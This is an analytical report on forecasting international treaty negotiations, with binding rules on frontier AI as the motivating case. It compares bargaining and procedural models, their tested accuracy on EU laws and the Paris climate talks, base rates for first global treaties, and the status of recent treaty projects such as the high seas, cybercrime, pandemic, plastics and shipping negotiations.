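The equal-gain rule prevents a deadlock in which each party waits for a different partner, because both partners rank a trade equally highly. But it requires comparing one party's satisfaction with another's, and economists have long doubted that such comparisons make sense. *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions* (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, 2004) reports that other ways of dividing the gains barely change the predictions.

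The model lists every possible trade and carries out the one with the largest gains first. It then deletes any trades this has made impossible and continues down the list. When the list is empty, a new round begins and the parties move partway back to their old positions. The more they care about an issue, the further they move back. A has a salience of 60 on strictness, so it keeps 40% of its concession and starts the second round at about 27. E has a salience of 30 on the fund, so it keeps 70% and starts at 62. Researchers usually run ten rounds, by which time the positions have settled.

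The forecaster also has to decide which issues the parties could link. For the Paris talks, Sprinz and colleagues ran one version of the model that allowed trades across all 13 issues and another that allowed them only within three groups, such as the financial issues. They had evidence that governments were negotiating finance fairly separately. For talks on frontier AI, the forecaster would similarly have to decide whether states could trade safety rules for access to chips, since different ministries often handle the two issues.

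Trades also affect parties that take no part in them. In the table, B and C together lose 990, almost twice what A and E gain. B wants a weaker rule and a smaller fund, so the trade moves both outcomes away from what it wants. If important parties lose more from other parties' trades than they gain from trades overall, the forecaster should expect opposition to the final package. But a loss does not automatically lead to a veto. B would accept a rule of up to 60 over the status quo, so a rise from 43 to 48 might annoy it without making it leave.

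Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman (2008), in *Outcomes of Collective Decisions With Externalities Predicted*, developed a version that rules out harmful trades. They applied it to 148 of the EU issues, each from a proposal with at least one other issue to trade. When the model allowed only trades that harmed nobody, its prediction differed from the compromise forecast on only 8 issues. When it ruled out only trades that harmed members of the two trading groups, its prediction differed on 65. Trades that benefit some parties and harm nobody therefore seem to be rare, at least within a single EU proposal.

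### The expected utility model

Some negotiators put pressure on opponents instead of trading with them. In the 1980s, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed a model of this behavior, known as the expected utility model. In it, each party compares the average result it expects from challenging a rival with the average result it expects from leaving that rival alone.

The model starts from the weighted median, the position at which half of the total weight lies on either side. In the five-party example that is B's position, 35. Every party then considers challenging every other party to adopt its position. The other party resists with a probability equal to its salience, expressed as a fraction, and otherwise gives in. If it resists, the challenger wins with probability P, which depends on how much support each side has. The value of a challenge is

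s × [P × win + (1 − P) × lose] + (1 − s) × win

where s is the rival's salience.

Suppose E considers challenging A. D prefers E's position to A's, while B and C prefer A's. The model weights each party's support by its influence, its salience and how much closer it is to one position than to the other. That gives E a 45% chance of winning. The two positions are 50 points apart, so winning is worth 50 to E and losing is worth −50. A's salience is 60, so A gives in without a fight 40% of the time. The challenge is therefore worth about 17 points to E.

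In the model, if E does nothing, A has a 50% chance of staying where it is and a 50% chance of moving to the median. Moving would bring A 15 points closer to E, so waiting is worth 7.5 to E. E should challenge. For A, challenging E is worth about 10, because E cares so much that it almost always resists. Waiting is worth 17.5, because E has a 50% chance of moving 35 points to the median. A should therefore wait, even though it would probably win a contest.

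This calculation leaves out two parts of the model. One adjusts for each party's willingness to take risks, which the model calculates from how exposed that party's position is to challenges from others. The other estimates how each side thinks its opponent sees the contest, which makes four calculations for every pair. The parties then change their positions in response to the challenges, and a new round begins. The process usually stops after about three rounds, when the parties expect the drawbacks of further talks to outweigh the benefits.

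Outsiders have struggled to check the model because Bueno de Mesquita has not published the code, which his former firm owns, although he has described the mathematics in papers and books. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita’s Group Decision Model*, reconstructed it from those descriptions and reproduced his published results fairly closely. They found errors in the descriptions and differences between versions. In 1985, for instance, he assumed that a rival left alone would always keep its position, but a year later he put the probability at 50%. That choice can change who challenges whom. Under the 1985 assumption, waiting is worth nothing, so A would challenge E as well.

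### The Predictioneer's Game

Bueno de Mesquita later replaced this model with a more elaborate one, named after his 2009 book *The Predictioneer's Game*. It again divides the negotiation into games between two parties. Each pair plays twice per round, once with each party moving first, so the 16 parties in the Paris study would play 240 games per round.

In each game, the first party can make a proposal, which the second can accept or answer with a counter-proposal. The first can then offer a compromise or try to coerce the second by harming its interests. In talks on frontier AI, coercion might mean restricting chip exports. If the first offers a compromise, the second can negotiate or turn to coercion itself. A party under coercion either retaliates or gives in. A game can therefore end in agreement, surrender, a damaging clash or, if neither side proposes anything, the status quo.

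The parties do not know how tough their opponents are. A hawk would rather coerce a rival than compromise, while a dove prefers to compromise. A retaliatory party fights back against coercion, while a pacific one gives in to avoid further costs. At first each party gives every opponent a 50% chance of being a hawk and a 50% chance of being retaliatory. It then updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a hawk would threaten E 80% of the time and a dove 20% of the time. If A threatens E, E's belief that A is a hawk rises to

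(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The new model also needs a fourth input, called resolve, though despite the name a high score means that a party is flexible. Scores run from 0, for a party that refuses any compromise, to 100, for one that would accept any outcome to get a deal. The score limits which proposals count as credible. If A's position is 20 and its score is 30, a proposal of 45 is credible because it is 25 points away, but a proposal of 60 is not, unless A would give in to coercion. A party's next position is the weighted average of the credible proposals it receives. Resolve is hard to estimate after the fact. Bueno de Mesquita had scores for only nine EU issues and gave every party a score of 50 on the other 162.

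The forecast for each round is the weighted average of all credible proposals. The model needs a rule for choosing which round's forecast to use, since real negotiators don't know how many rounds there will be. It stops when the parties' combined results, measured in two ways, would get worse in the next round. It then averages the forecasts for that round and the rounds just before and after. Bueno de Mesquita calls these stopping conditions examples of his "arbitrary heuristic rules". The version used for the Paris talks could also stop when a single veto player preferred to end the game.

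The model's results depend both on game theory and on the rules Bueno de Mesquita chose for estimating the costs of coercion and for changing each party's influence, salience and resolve between rounds. He accepts that other researchers could choose different rules, and left it to later work to test how much the rules matter. He does test for uncertainty in the inputs by running the model many times with slightly different numbers and reporting the range that contains 95% of the results.

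He expects the model to work best where parties can coerce each other, and less well where the same parties meet repeatedly and trade favours. By that standard, it suits the US-China contest over chips better than the drafting of a UN resolution.

### Procedural models

Procedural models start from the formal rules. The forecaster establishes who can propose, who can amend and how many parties must accept, then works out what each party would do at its turn. This combines the veto model with the agenda-setter model. In the five-party example, E would propose 30 under unanimity, or 45 if failure left A 15 points worse off.

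These models usually leave out influence and salience. Their forecasts depend on the fallback (the "reference point") and the ideal point of the party that is hardest to satisfy. A small error in either can change the forecast a lot. If A's ideal point were 25 instead of 20, E could get 40 instead of 30, whereas the compromise forecast would rise by less than 2 points. If the reference point were 5 instead of 10, E could get 35 instead of 30, and the compromise forecast would not change.

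The reference point is what would happen if the talks failed, which may differ from the current rule. If a temporary agreement is about to expire, for example, failure would remove the existing limits. For a first treaty on frontier AI, the reference point would be the national laws and company practices in place when the talks fail, and these could change during the talks.

Written rules also leave room for interpretation. Schneider and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether the European Commission can ignore requests to propose a law, and about whether the Parliament or the Council moves first in drafting a compromise. Researchers can therefore build different models of the same procedure. The rules of international forums are often even less clear. The autonomous weapons talks, for example, follow an unwritten practice of consensus. Some researchers combine the two approaches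 in mixed models, in which the parties first bargain informally and then settle what remains by the formal rules.

### Which models can predict failure

| Model | Inputs | Main assumptions | Output | Can it predict failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise model | Position, influence, salience | Failure is very costly, so everyone gives way | One point per issue | No |
| Exchange Model | The same, for at least two issues | Pairs of parties make trades that benefit both equally | One point per issue, plus the trades and their effects on others | Indirectly, if trades harm important parties |
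| Expected utility model | Position, influence, salience | Parties challenge rivals when they expect to gain by it | One point per issue, plus each party's moves | Indirectly, if the parties stay far apart |
| Predictioneer's Game | Position, influence, salience, resolve | Parties bargain or coerce, and learn how tough their rivals are | One point per issue for each round, with a range if the inputs vary | Indirectly, if pairs keep the status quo or clash, or a veto player stops early |
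| Procedural models | Ideal points, reference point, decision rule, order of moves | Parties follow the formal rules and know each other's preferences | One point or a range of possible outcomes | Yes, if no proposal can pass |

The compromise model cannot predict failure because its forecast always lies between the lowest and highest positions, whether or not anyone would veto the result. A sixth party that wanted 5 would veto any stricter rule, but if it had little influence, the forecast would barely change.

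The exact Nash solution includes a no-agreement outcome, so it can show when no possible deal would benefit every party. Procedural models can do the same for any decision rule, including majority voting, which makes them the most direct way to predict failure. But they predict it only when no acceptable proposal exists. Talks can also fail because delegations hide their limits or misjudge how far others will go. Bueno de Mesquita's two models allow for some of these mistakes, but their main forecast is a point on the scale, so a forecaster has to infer a breakdown from the parties' behaviour.

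The Exchange Model can help identify issues that might cause negotiations to break down. Sprinz and colleagues recount that Stokman used it before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference to predict, correctly, that two issues would block a comprehensive agreement: whether the new treaty would extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make emission cuts that others could verify. For frontier AI, a forecaster could look for similar obstacles by measuring positions on inspections, compute limits and access to chips on separate scales, instead of using a single scale of strictness.

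## How accurate those models have been

Researchers usually test these models by entering what each party wanted before a decision and comparing the forecast with the outcome. They measure accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. In the main tests, the better models missed by about 20 points. Always guessing 50 would miss by an average of 25 points if outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, and by 50 points on an issue where the only possible outcomes were 0 and 100.

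### Tests on EU laws

Most of the evidence comes from 162 issues in EU lawmaking that Robert Thomson and colleagues published in *The European Union Decides* (2006). The issues arose in 66 proposals from when the EU had 15 members. For each issue, the researchers asked experts what the governments, the Commission and the Parliament wanted and how much they cared, then recorded what was in the final law. Every issue has a recorded outcome, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a model can predict that talks will fail.

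Christopher Achen compared the models for the book and found that the compromise model did at least as well as any of the more complex ones. But a plain average of the positions, which ignores influence and salience, was just as accurate. Weights often change an average very little. In the earlier five-party example, the plain average is 45 and the weighted one is 43.

Bueno de Mesquita later published errors for several models on the same 162 issues.

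| Model | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, all parties equally influential | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Weighted average, influence based on voting rules | 23.7 | 14.0 |
| Predictioneer's Game, without data on resolve | 22.8 | 12.7 |
| Weighted median position | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Expected utility model | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Best model of Schneider and colleagues | 19.5 | Not reported |

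Half of a model's forecasts miss by less than its median error. The means are much higher than the medians because every model missed some outcomes by a long way. The 33 issues with two possible answers probably explain part of this, since a forecast of 40 on such an issue must be wrong by either 40 or 60. If the outcomes of the other 129 issues were spread evenly, always guessing 50 would give a mean error of about 30. The weighted average has a lower mean error than that, but the expected utility model does not.

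Small differences in the table may come from the data. In *Power in the European Union*, Golub (2020) notes that Schneider and colleagues filled in missing positions with estimates, which he considers a serious problem. He suspects that Bueno de Mesquita used the same estimates.

*Resolving controversy in the European Union* describes how Thomson's team later extended the data to 331 issues from 125 proposals made between 1999 and 2009. In Thomson's 2011 book of the same title, procedural models again did worse than bargaining models. The most accurate model in the book was a version of the Nash bargaining solution that ignores what happens if talks fail. When Golub tried it on the older issues, it did not beat the compromise model.

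### Would better influence scores help?

Measuring influence by voting weights looks like a weakness in these models, because EU governments with more votes do not get laws closer to what they want. Experts disagree too much to easily supply better numbers. When fifteen practitioners rated each government's power from 0 to 100, Ireland's scores ranged from 10 to 80 and Luxembourg's from 0 to 95.

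Golub therefore had a computer search for the influence scores that would have best predicted the 162 outcomes. The program started with 100 sets of scores, then repeatedly combined the most accurate sets and made small random changes until the forecasts stopped improving. In one version each score had to stay within the practitioners' range, and in another it could take any value from 0 to 100.

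| EU procedure | Issues | Mean error with voting weights | Best scores within practitioners' range | Best scores without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament only consulted, majority vote | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Parliament only consulted, unanimity | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Parliament must agree, majority vote | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| Parliament must agree, unanimity | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

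The last two columns do not show how well anyone could have forecast the outcomes, because the program used those outcomes to find the best fit. In the bottom row, it chose 17 scores to fit only 12 issues. Some of the results are also hard to believe. Where the Parliament had to agree and governments voted by majority, the best fit made Sweden the most powerful actor and gave France, Germany, Italy and Britain no influence.

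Even with hindsight, the compromise model missed by about 20 points under the two majority procedures, which cover 111 of the 162 issues. Better influence scores alone would therefore not make it precise. The remaining error must come from the other data or from the model itself, and Golub leaves both possibilities open.

### Measurement error and the cost of failure

Procedural models may have done badly in these tests because small errors in the data can greatly change their forecasts. Jonathan Slapin warned in 2014 that noisy data could make a procedural model look worse than a bargaining model even if it described the process correctly. But Justin Leinaweaver and Robert Thomson concluded that same year that the bargaining models' advantage was robust to measurement error.

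Two political scientists later tested both kinds of model on 35 disputes between 1997 and 2013 over the EU's rules for national budgets. They also measured how much errors in the data mattered by assuming that the procedural model had predicted every outcome correctly, then randomly changing some of the parties' positions. After the changes, the model's predictions were off by about 10 points on average, compared with about 3 for the compromise model in the same test. Slapin's concern is therefore justified, but an effect of this size would not explain every gap between the models.

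The assumed consequences of failing to agree made a larger difference in their test. A procedural model that treated the existing rule on each issue as the fallback missed by 31 points. A second version assumed that failure would be so damaging that nobody would block a deal to keep the existing rule, and its error was 20. The compromise model's error was 18.5. The second procedural model was closer to the outcome on 18 issues and the compromise model on 11, with six ties. The second procedural model was often exactly right, but its misses were larger.

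The assumption suited these negotiations because failure could have kept some countries out of the euro in 1997 and delayed bailouts during the debt crisis. The researchers chose the case partly for this reason, so their result does not show that forecasters should always ignore the status quo. Forecasters should estimate how bad it would be for each government if the whole package failed, since a government may accept a clause it dislikes to save the rest. A procedural model also needs reliable data on positions. When the researchers added more random error to the data, the model that had come second dropped to third from last.

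### Is the model right 90% of the time?

Bueno de Mesquita's models are best known for a much more impressive figure, 90% accuracy. According to ABC7 News' *Hoover scholar predicts U.N. climate conference failure*, he said before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference that this figure came from a declassified CIA study and that academic evaluations of his published predictions had found about the same. Scientific American's *Game Theory* also attributes the figure to a CIA assessment.

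The evidence for the expected utility model's accuracy comes mainly from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who evaluated the model and called it Policon. Bueno de Mesquita cites a success rate of about 90% in more than 1,700 real forecasts. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs had also been right about 90% of the time. If so, the CIA could have asked the analysts for a forecast instead of using the model.

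Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out Feder's findings on precision. Feder found that the model's and the analysts' forecasts were both "on target", or roughly right, about 90% of the time, but the model's forecasts hit the "bull's eye" in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts'. Feder also reported that when the two disagreed, the model was right.

This is a good answer to Green, but it also means the 90% figure does not show that the forecasts are precise. Bueno de Mesquita himself says the figure's exact meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the evaluations do not explain how they measured accuracy. A forecast that a government will tighten a rule may count as correct even if it is badly wrong about how much.

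Forecasts for the 2015 Paris climate conference by his newer model, the Predictioneer's Game, show how much the definition of accuracy matters. They came within 10 points of the outcome on 4 of 13 issues, within 20 on 8 and within 30 on 11. For at least 90% of them to be correct, any forecast within 35 points of the outcome would have to count.

The expected utility model, which Feder evaluated, missed the EU outcomes by 30 points on average. Bueno de Mesquita attributes this to the EU's cooperative politics. He may be right, but Feder's looser standard could also explain the difference. It is hard to tell which matters more without the original CIA forecasts and the rules for scoring them.

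Bueno de Mesquita (2010) also argues that experts accumulate facts about a subject, but their training does not give them a reliable way to turn those facts into predictions. He therefore asks experts for the inputs and uses a model to make the forecast. Feder's comparison supports this approach, but the Paris results do not.

### The 2011 test of the Predictioneer's Game

Bueno de Mesquita introduced the Predictioneer's Game to academic readers in 2011 with a test on EU data. Only nine issues, separate from the 162, had scores for resolve, the model's measure of flexibility. The table compares his model's errors with those of the weighted average, treating all parties as equally influential.

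| Issues | Predictioneer's Game, median error | Mean error | Weighted average, median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, with resolve scores | 7.7 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| The same 9, everyone's resolve set to 50 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| 37 with no earlier EU policy to fall back on | 8.2 | 16.9 | 8.6 | 19.4 |
| 111 from new laws rather than amendments | 12.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 23.8 |
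| All 162 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 14.4 | 22.5 |

With complete data, the new model clearly did best. Without the resolve scores, its mean error more than doubled and was almost twice that of the weighted average. Using voting rules to set influence lowered the median error to 10.1, but the mean error stayed near 22.

Bueno de Mesquita concludes that resolve is valuable information. But with only nine issues, two or three very bad forecasts could account for most of the increase in the mean. The test also shows that the model can go badly wrong when one of its inputs is a guess. Forecasters seldom have good resolve scores, so they should not expect the errors in the first row until someone repeats that result on many more issues.

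The model's advantage on the other issues was small and depended on the measure. Its median error was lower than the weighted average's in all three groups, but its mean error on the full set was slightly higher. The new model did better on both measures for the 37 issues where the EU had no earlier policy, which Bueno de Mesquita had picked out in advance because he expected harder bargaining there. He also looked at the 99 of the 162 issues on which the two forecasts differed. In a regression that included both forecasts, the weighted average predicted the outcomes of these 99 issues better.

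### Copenhagen and the long-range climate forecasts

In the EU tests, researchers applied the models to decisions governments had already made. Forecasts published before a decision are a fairer test because nobody can adjust the inputs after seeing the result. The best-known forecasts of this kind for global talks are about climate.

Bueno de Mesquita's prediction that the Copenhagen climate conference would fail was public by August 2009, four months beforehand, as Grist's *The computer has spoken* (2009) reported. For forecasts like this, he asks experts what each party privately wants, according to Mother Jones (2009). He expected "a feel-good agreement" with "no teeth", ABC7 News reported. He was right that the conference would produce nothing binding, but few delegates were pleased with the outcome.

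The prediction was correct but not unusual. That August, Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the odds of a comprehensive treaty "vanishingly small", according to Grist's *Lower expectations for Copenhagen, says Foreign Affairs journal* (2009). Since an informed observer could reach the same answer without a model, the result is little evidence that the model helped. Frans Stokman's forecast with the Exchange Model is somewhat better evidence, because he also named the two issues that would block a deal.

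After the Cancún conference in December 2010, Bueno de Mesquita thought the next conference, in Durban, was more likely to repeat Copenhagen than to succeed, Scientific American reported. Governments did not conclude a treaty in Durban, but they agreed to negotiate a deal with legal force by 2015, which became the Paris Agreement. Peter Wood, an Australian mathematician in the same article, was too optimistic in thinking that a global treaty was possible by the end of 2011.

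Bueno de Mesquita also said that governments would probably never conclude a major treaty to reduce greenhouse gases, and that it would not work if they did. They adopted the Paris Agreement five years later, so on a plain reading the first part was wrong. Paris arguably fits his general rule that universal treaties either ask for little change or lack credible monitoring and penalties, since each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. But if his forecast counts as right both when governments adopt no treaty and when they adopt a weak one, it is hard to see what would count against it.

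His longest-range forecasts cannot be scored yet. He expected rich countries to adopt stricter standards than the Kyoto Protocol's over 30 to 40 years, while public support gradually weakened as emissions grew in China, India and Brazil. He predicted that the world would recognise by 2050 that multilateral efforts were not working, and that the political will for tougher rules would be almost gone by 2100.

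### The Paris forecasts

Sprinz and colleagues ran the most useful test for anyone forecasting AI talks, because it covered a global negotiation that had to satisfy every major government. They compared two kinds of model with a survey of experts on the same 13 issues. They invited 104 experts in September 2015, and 38 replied. A third were researchers, a quarter were government negotiators, and most came from Western countries. The teams published their forecasts in October and November, before the conference opened on 30 November.

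The forecasts the researchers later scored differ slightly from the published ones. The two modelling teams had used different influence scores, so the researchers reran the models with a common set. They report that this did not change the main findings.

| Method | Mean error | Issues within 10 points | Issues more than 30 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 | 6 | 1 |
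| Exchange Model, trades only within groups of related issues | 18.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Always guessing 50 | 18.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Single experts | 20.8 | – | – |
| Exchange Model, trades across all issues | 24.4 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers did not include the guess of 50, the middle of the scale, but its score can be calculated from the outcomes they recorded. Guessing 50 on all 13 issues would have been about as accurate as the best model and more accurate than the other two, and it requires no knowledge of climate politics. The models can still be useful for identifying possible trades and obstacles.

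The average of the experts' forecasts did better than that, and it also beat the typical single expert on all 13 issues, because optimists and pessimists partly cancelled each other out. Its advantage over the models was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few issues. Excluding the emission goals for 2050 and 2100, for which the data on positions were incomplete, the experts' average missed by 11.6 points, the better Exchange Model by 17.1 and the Predictioneer's Game by 18.0. Always guessing 50 would have missed by 15.9.

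The experts and the models tended to make different mistakes. On the amount of climate finance, the outcome was an unspecified increase above 100 billion dollars a year, which scores 20. The experts' average was 17, while the models predicted between 41 and 60. The models did much better on the goal for 2100. Governments agreed on net zero emissions, which scores 80. The models predicted between 85 and 91, while the experts' average was 33.

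This suggests that combining expert and model forecasts could help. Averaging the experts' forecast with that of the better Exchange Model gives a mean error of 14.0, slightly below the experts' 14.9. But choosing this combination now relies on already knowing which model did best.

The issue closest to the subject of binding AI rules was the legal form of the duty to cut emissions. The researchers gave it a scale with several steps:

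| Score | Legal form |
|---|---|
| 0 | No binding agreement |
| 30 | Binding agreement without national targets |
| 50 | Binding agreement with a duty to have a target, which is not itself binding |
| 70 | The same, plus a duty to measure, report and verify |
| 100 | Binding national targets as well |

Governments reached 70. The experts' average was 60, with individual answers from 0 to 70, and the models predicted between 45 and 53. Before the conference, *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations* (Stokman and Thomson, 2015) predicted a binding agreement that would require each country to have a target but would not make the target itself binding. The forecast was right about the basic design but underestimated the reporting duties. Asking only whether Paris would be binding would have missed most of this.

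Stokman and Thomson were less successful at predicting what would obstruct a deal. They named three serious obstacles: how to divide duties between rich and poor countries, how to verify emission cuts, and who should pay. On verification, they expected China and the EU to hold out for opposite positions. They also warned that a deal would be far more difficult if governments negotiated finance separately from the other issues. Governments apparently did so and still reached an agreement. Since Stokman and Thomson gave no probability of failure, their warning cannot be scored as right or wrong, but it made agreement look harder than it proved to be.

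### Disagreement over what Paris had decided

To score the forecasts, the researchers first had to establish what governments had agreed. They asked twelve independent experts to place the outcome on each of the 13 scales, and six replied. On eight issues their answers were more than 20 points apart, although they were describing a published text.

Respondents may have answered carelessly because the survey was done by email, but the Paris text was also ambiguous. A member of one large negotiating team told the researchers that delegates spent much of a May 2016 conference in Bonn working out what they had decided in Paris. Vague wording helps governments agree because each can present the result as a success, but it leaves forecasters without a clear outcome to measure their predictions against.

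The researchers then coded the outcomes themselves, twice, with almost identical results. They listed the articles that supported each score, so their judgements are easy to check. But the team was judging the accuracy of forecasts it had published, and agreement between its own two codings does not show that outsiders would have agreed.

Scoring the outcomes differently could change the ranking. Over the 13 issues, the errors of the experts' average total 194 points and those of the better Exchange Model total 242, a gap of 48. On the legal framework for adapting to climate change, the researchers scored the outcome at 50, between a collective provision at 40 and non-binding national commitments at 80. If they had scored it at 70, the gap would have shrunk to 8 points, or less than one point per issue.

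## Forecasts from past treaties and from human and machine forecasters

Bargaining models require each party's position on a proposal, but no government has yet proposed limits on frontier models for the United States and China to take positions on. A forecaster can instead start from a base rate, which is how often states have reached similar agreements before. The base rate depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster counts as similar, a set called the reference class.

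### From a list of cases to a probability

One possible reference class is technologies that governments came to see as dangerous. A forecaster could count how many led to a first binding global limit supported by Washington and Moscow, the leading powers for most of the period.

| Technology | Start of the clock | First binding global limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945, first use | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 |
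| Weapons in space | 1957, first satellite | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 10 |
| CFCs | 1974, discovery of the threat to ozone | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Blinding lasers | 1986, first calls for a ban | CCW protocol, 1995 | 9 |
| Human cloning | 1997, Dolly the sheep | None by 2026 | 29 |
| State cyber operations | 1998, first UN resolution | None by 2026 | 28 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014, first CCW talks | None by 2026 | 12 |

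States adopted four treaties in a combined 119 years of waiting, a rate of about 0.034 a year. The total has to include the unfinished cases, because leaving them out would more than double the rate, to 4 in 50 years.

If the yearly rate r stays constant, the chance that the event happens within t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

where e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing happens in all that time. A rate of 0.034 gives 15% within five years and 29% within ten.

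Great powers may find it harder to agree now than during the Cold War, which is a reason to count only the years since 1990. That leaves one treaty in 74 years, and a five-year chance of 7%. Dropping cloning and cyber operations instead, on the grounds that they have little in common with AI, gives 28%. Dropping cyber operations is hard to justify, though, because they resemble AI in that the software is difficult to inspect and the same skills serve attack and defence. With only seven cases, picked by hand, the list can't support an estimate much more precise than a range of roughly 7% to 28%.

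Assuming a constant rate also causes predictable errors. States cannot adopt a treaty next month if they have not started to negotiate it, so the true rate is close to zero at first. Later it rises around scheduled meetings. For example, the World Health Assembly meets every May, so it is much more likely to adopt a health treaty then than in October.

The formula overestimates success over long periods if some proposed treaties will never succeed. Suppose half of all proposals have a yearly success rate of 0.2 and the other half will never succeed. About 32% succeed within five years. A forecaster who fits a constant rate to that figure would expect 78% to succeed within twenty years, but the true share is 49%. The longer a proposal goes without becoming a treaty, the more likely it is to be one that never will.

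### Five recent global negotiations

Only one of the five main global treaty projects of recent years is in force. States adopted the high seas treaty, which allows for protected areas in international waters, in June 2023 after nearly twenty years of talks, according to Le Billon and Ladefoged (2026), in *What does China’s host bid mean for the High Seas Treaty?* They date the sixtieth ratification, which triggered entry into force, to January 2026. High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* puts it on 19 September 2025, which fits the treaty's 120-day wait and its entry into force on 17 January 2026. A year after that sixtieth ratification the treaty had 100 parties, as High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reported. China has ratified, but the United States has only signed, according to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*

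The UN cybercrime convention has many signatures but almost no ratifications. In July 2026, the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories, including China but not the United States, and three parties: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, records sixteen more signatures by late September, including India's but not the United States'. In November the convention had 95 signatures and still only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*.

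In May, Professor Carl Thayer of the University of New South Wales said the 40 ratifications could come before the end of 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* (2026). That now looks almost impossible. At the present pace of three ratifications in thirteen months, the fortieth would come around 2040, but that projection is no better because ratifications can speed up suddenly. The high seas treaty had about 15 at the end of 2024 and reached 60 nine months later, after governments hurried to ratify around a UN ocean conference.

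Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN cybercrime convention, which could create binding rules on AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI, and that Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before adding offences. Such a protocol would punish people who misuse AI but would not regulate the training of frontier models. It could still cause a forecasting question about "any binding AI treaty" to resolve as yes.

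The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025 but left for later an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed their target of May 2026. After the September round of negotiations, Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Forecasters who correctly predicted adoption by 2025 would have been wrong to expect binding law soon afterwards.

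The plastics talks have produced no treaty at all. The UN Environment Assembly ordered a legally binding instrument in March 2022, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*, and CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) notes that the plan was to finish in two years. Talks collapsed in Geneva in August 2025, as The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum* (2026) recounts. About 100 countries want to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on it. The chair has now drafted wording that could leave production out of the treaty before talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*

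The shipping case gives reason to doubt that majority voting can get around a veto. In April 2025, 63 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) backed a draft framework that would charge ships for excess emissions. The United States then threatened tariffs and port fees, and in October governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). China had openly supported the framework. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop it, according to the summary of the submission in National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026).

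On 4 December 2026 governments again postponed the IMO's decision on a shipping emissions fee, as Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026) reported. An observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) counted Panama and Liberia among the opponents. Both register very large fleets, and states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing. Once adopted, the rules would take 16 months to enter into force, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The United States had no formal veto at the IMO but got nearly the same result by making support for the rule expensive.

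| Treaty | Formal start | Adoption or breakdown | Decision rule | In force? | United States and China | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High seas treaty | December 2017, after talks since the 2000s | Adopted June 2023 | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote as fallback | Yes, January 2026 | US signed only; China ratified | High Seas Alliance, The Independent |
| Cybercrime convention | December 2019 | Adopted December 2024 | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote as fallback | No, 3 of 40 ratifications | US has not signed; China signed | UN Treaty Collection, La Prensa |
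| Pandemic agreement | December 2021 | Adopted May 2025; annex unfinished | Two-thirds vote possible; consensus preferred | No, not yet open for signature | US has left the WHO; China backed adoption | WHO, Africa Global Village |
| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | Talks collapsed August 2025; resume March 2027 | Consensus in practice; states dispute whether they may vote | No | Both take part | EIN Presswire, KSL |
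| Shipping emissions framework | July 2023 | Draft approved April 2025; adoption postponed in 2025 and 2026 | Consensus by habit; two-thirds vote possible | No | US opposed; China in favour in 2025 | The Maritime Executive, Head Topics |

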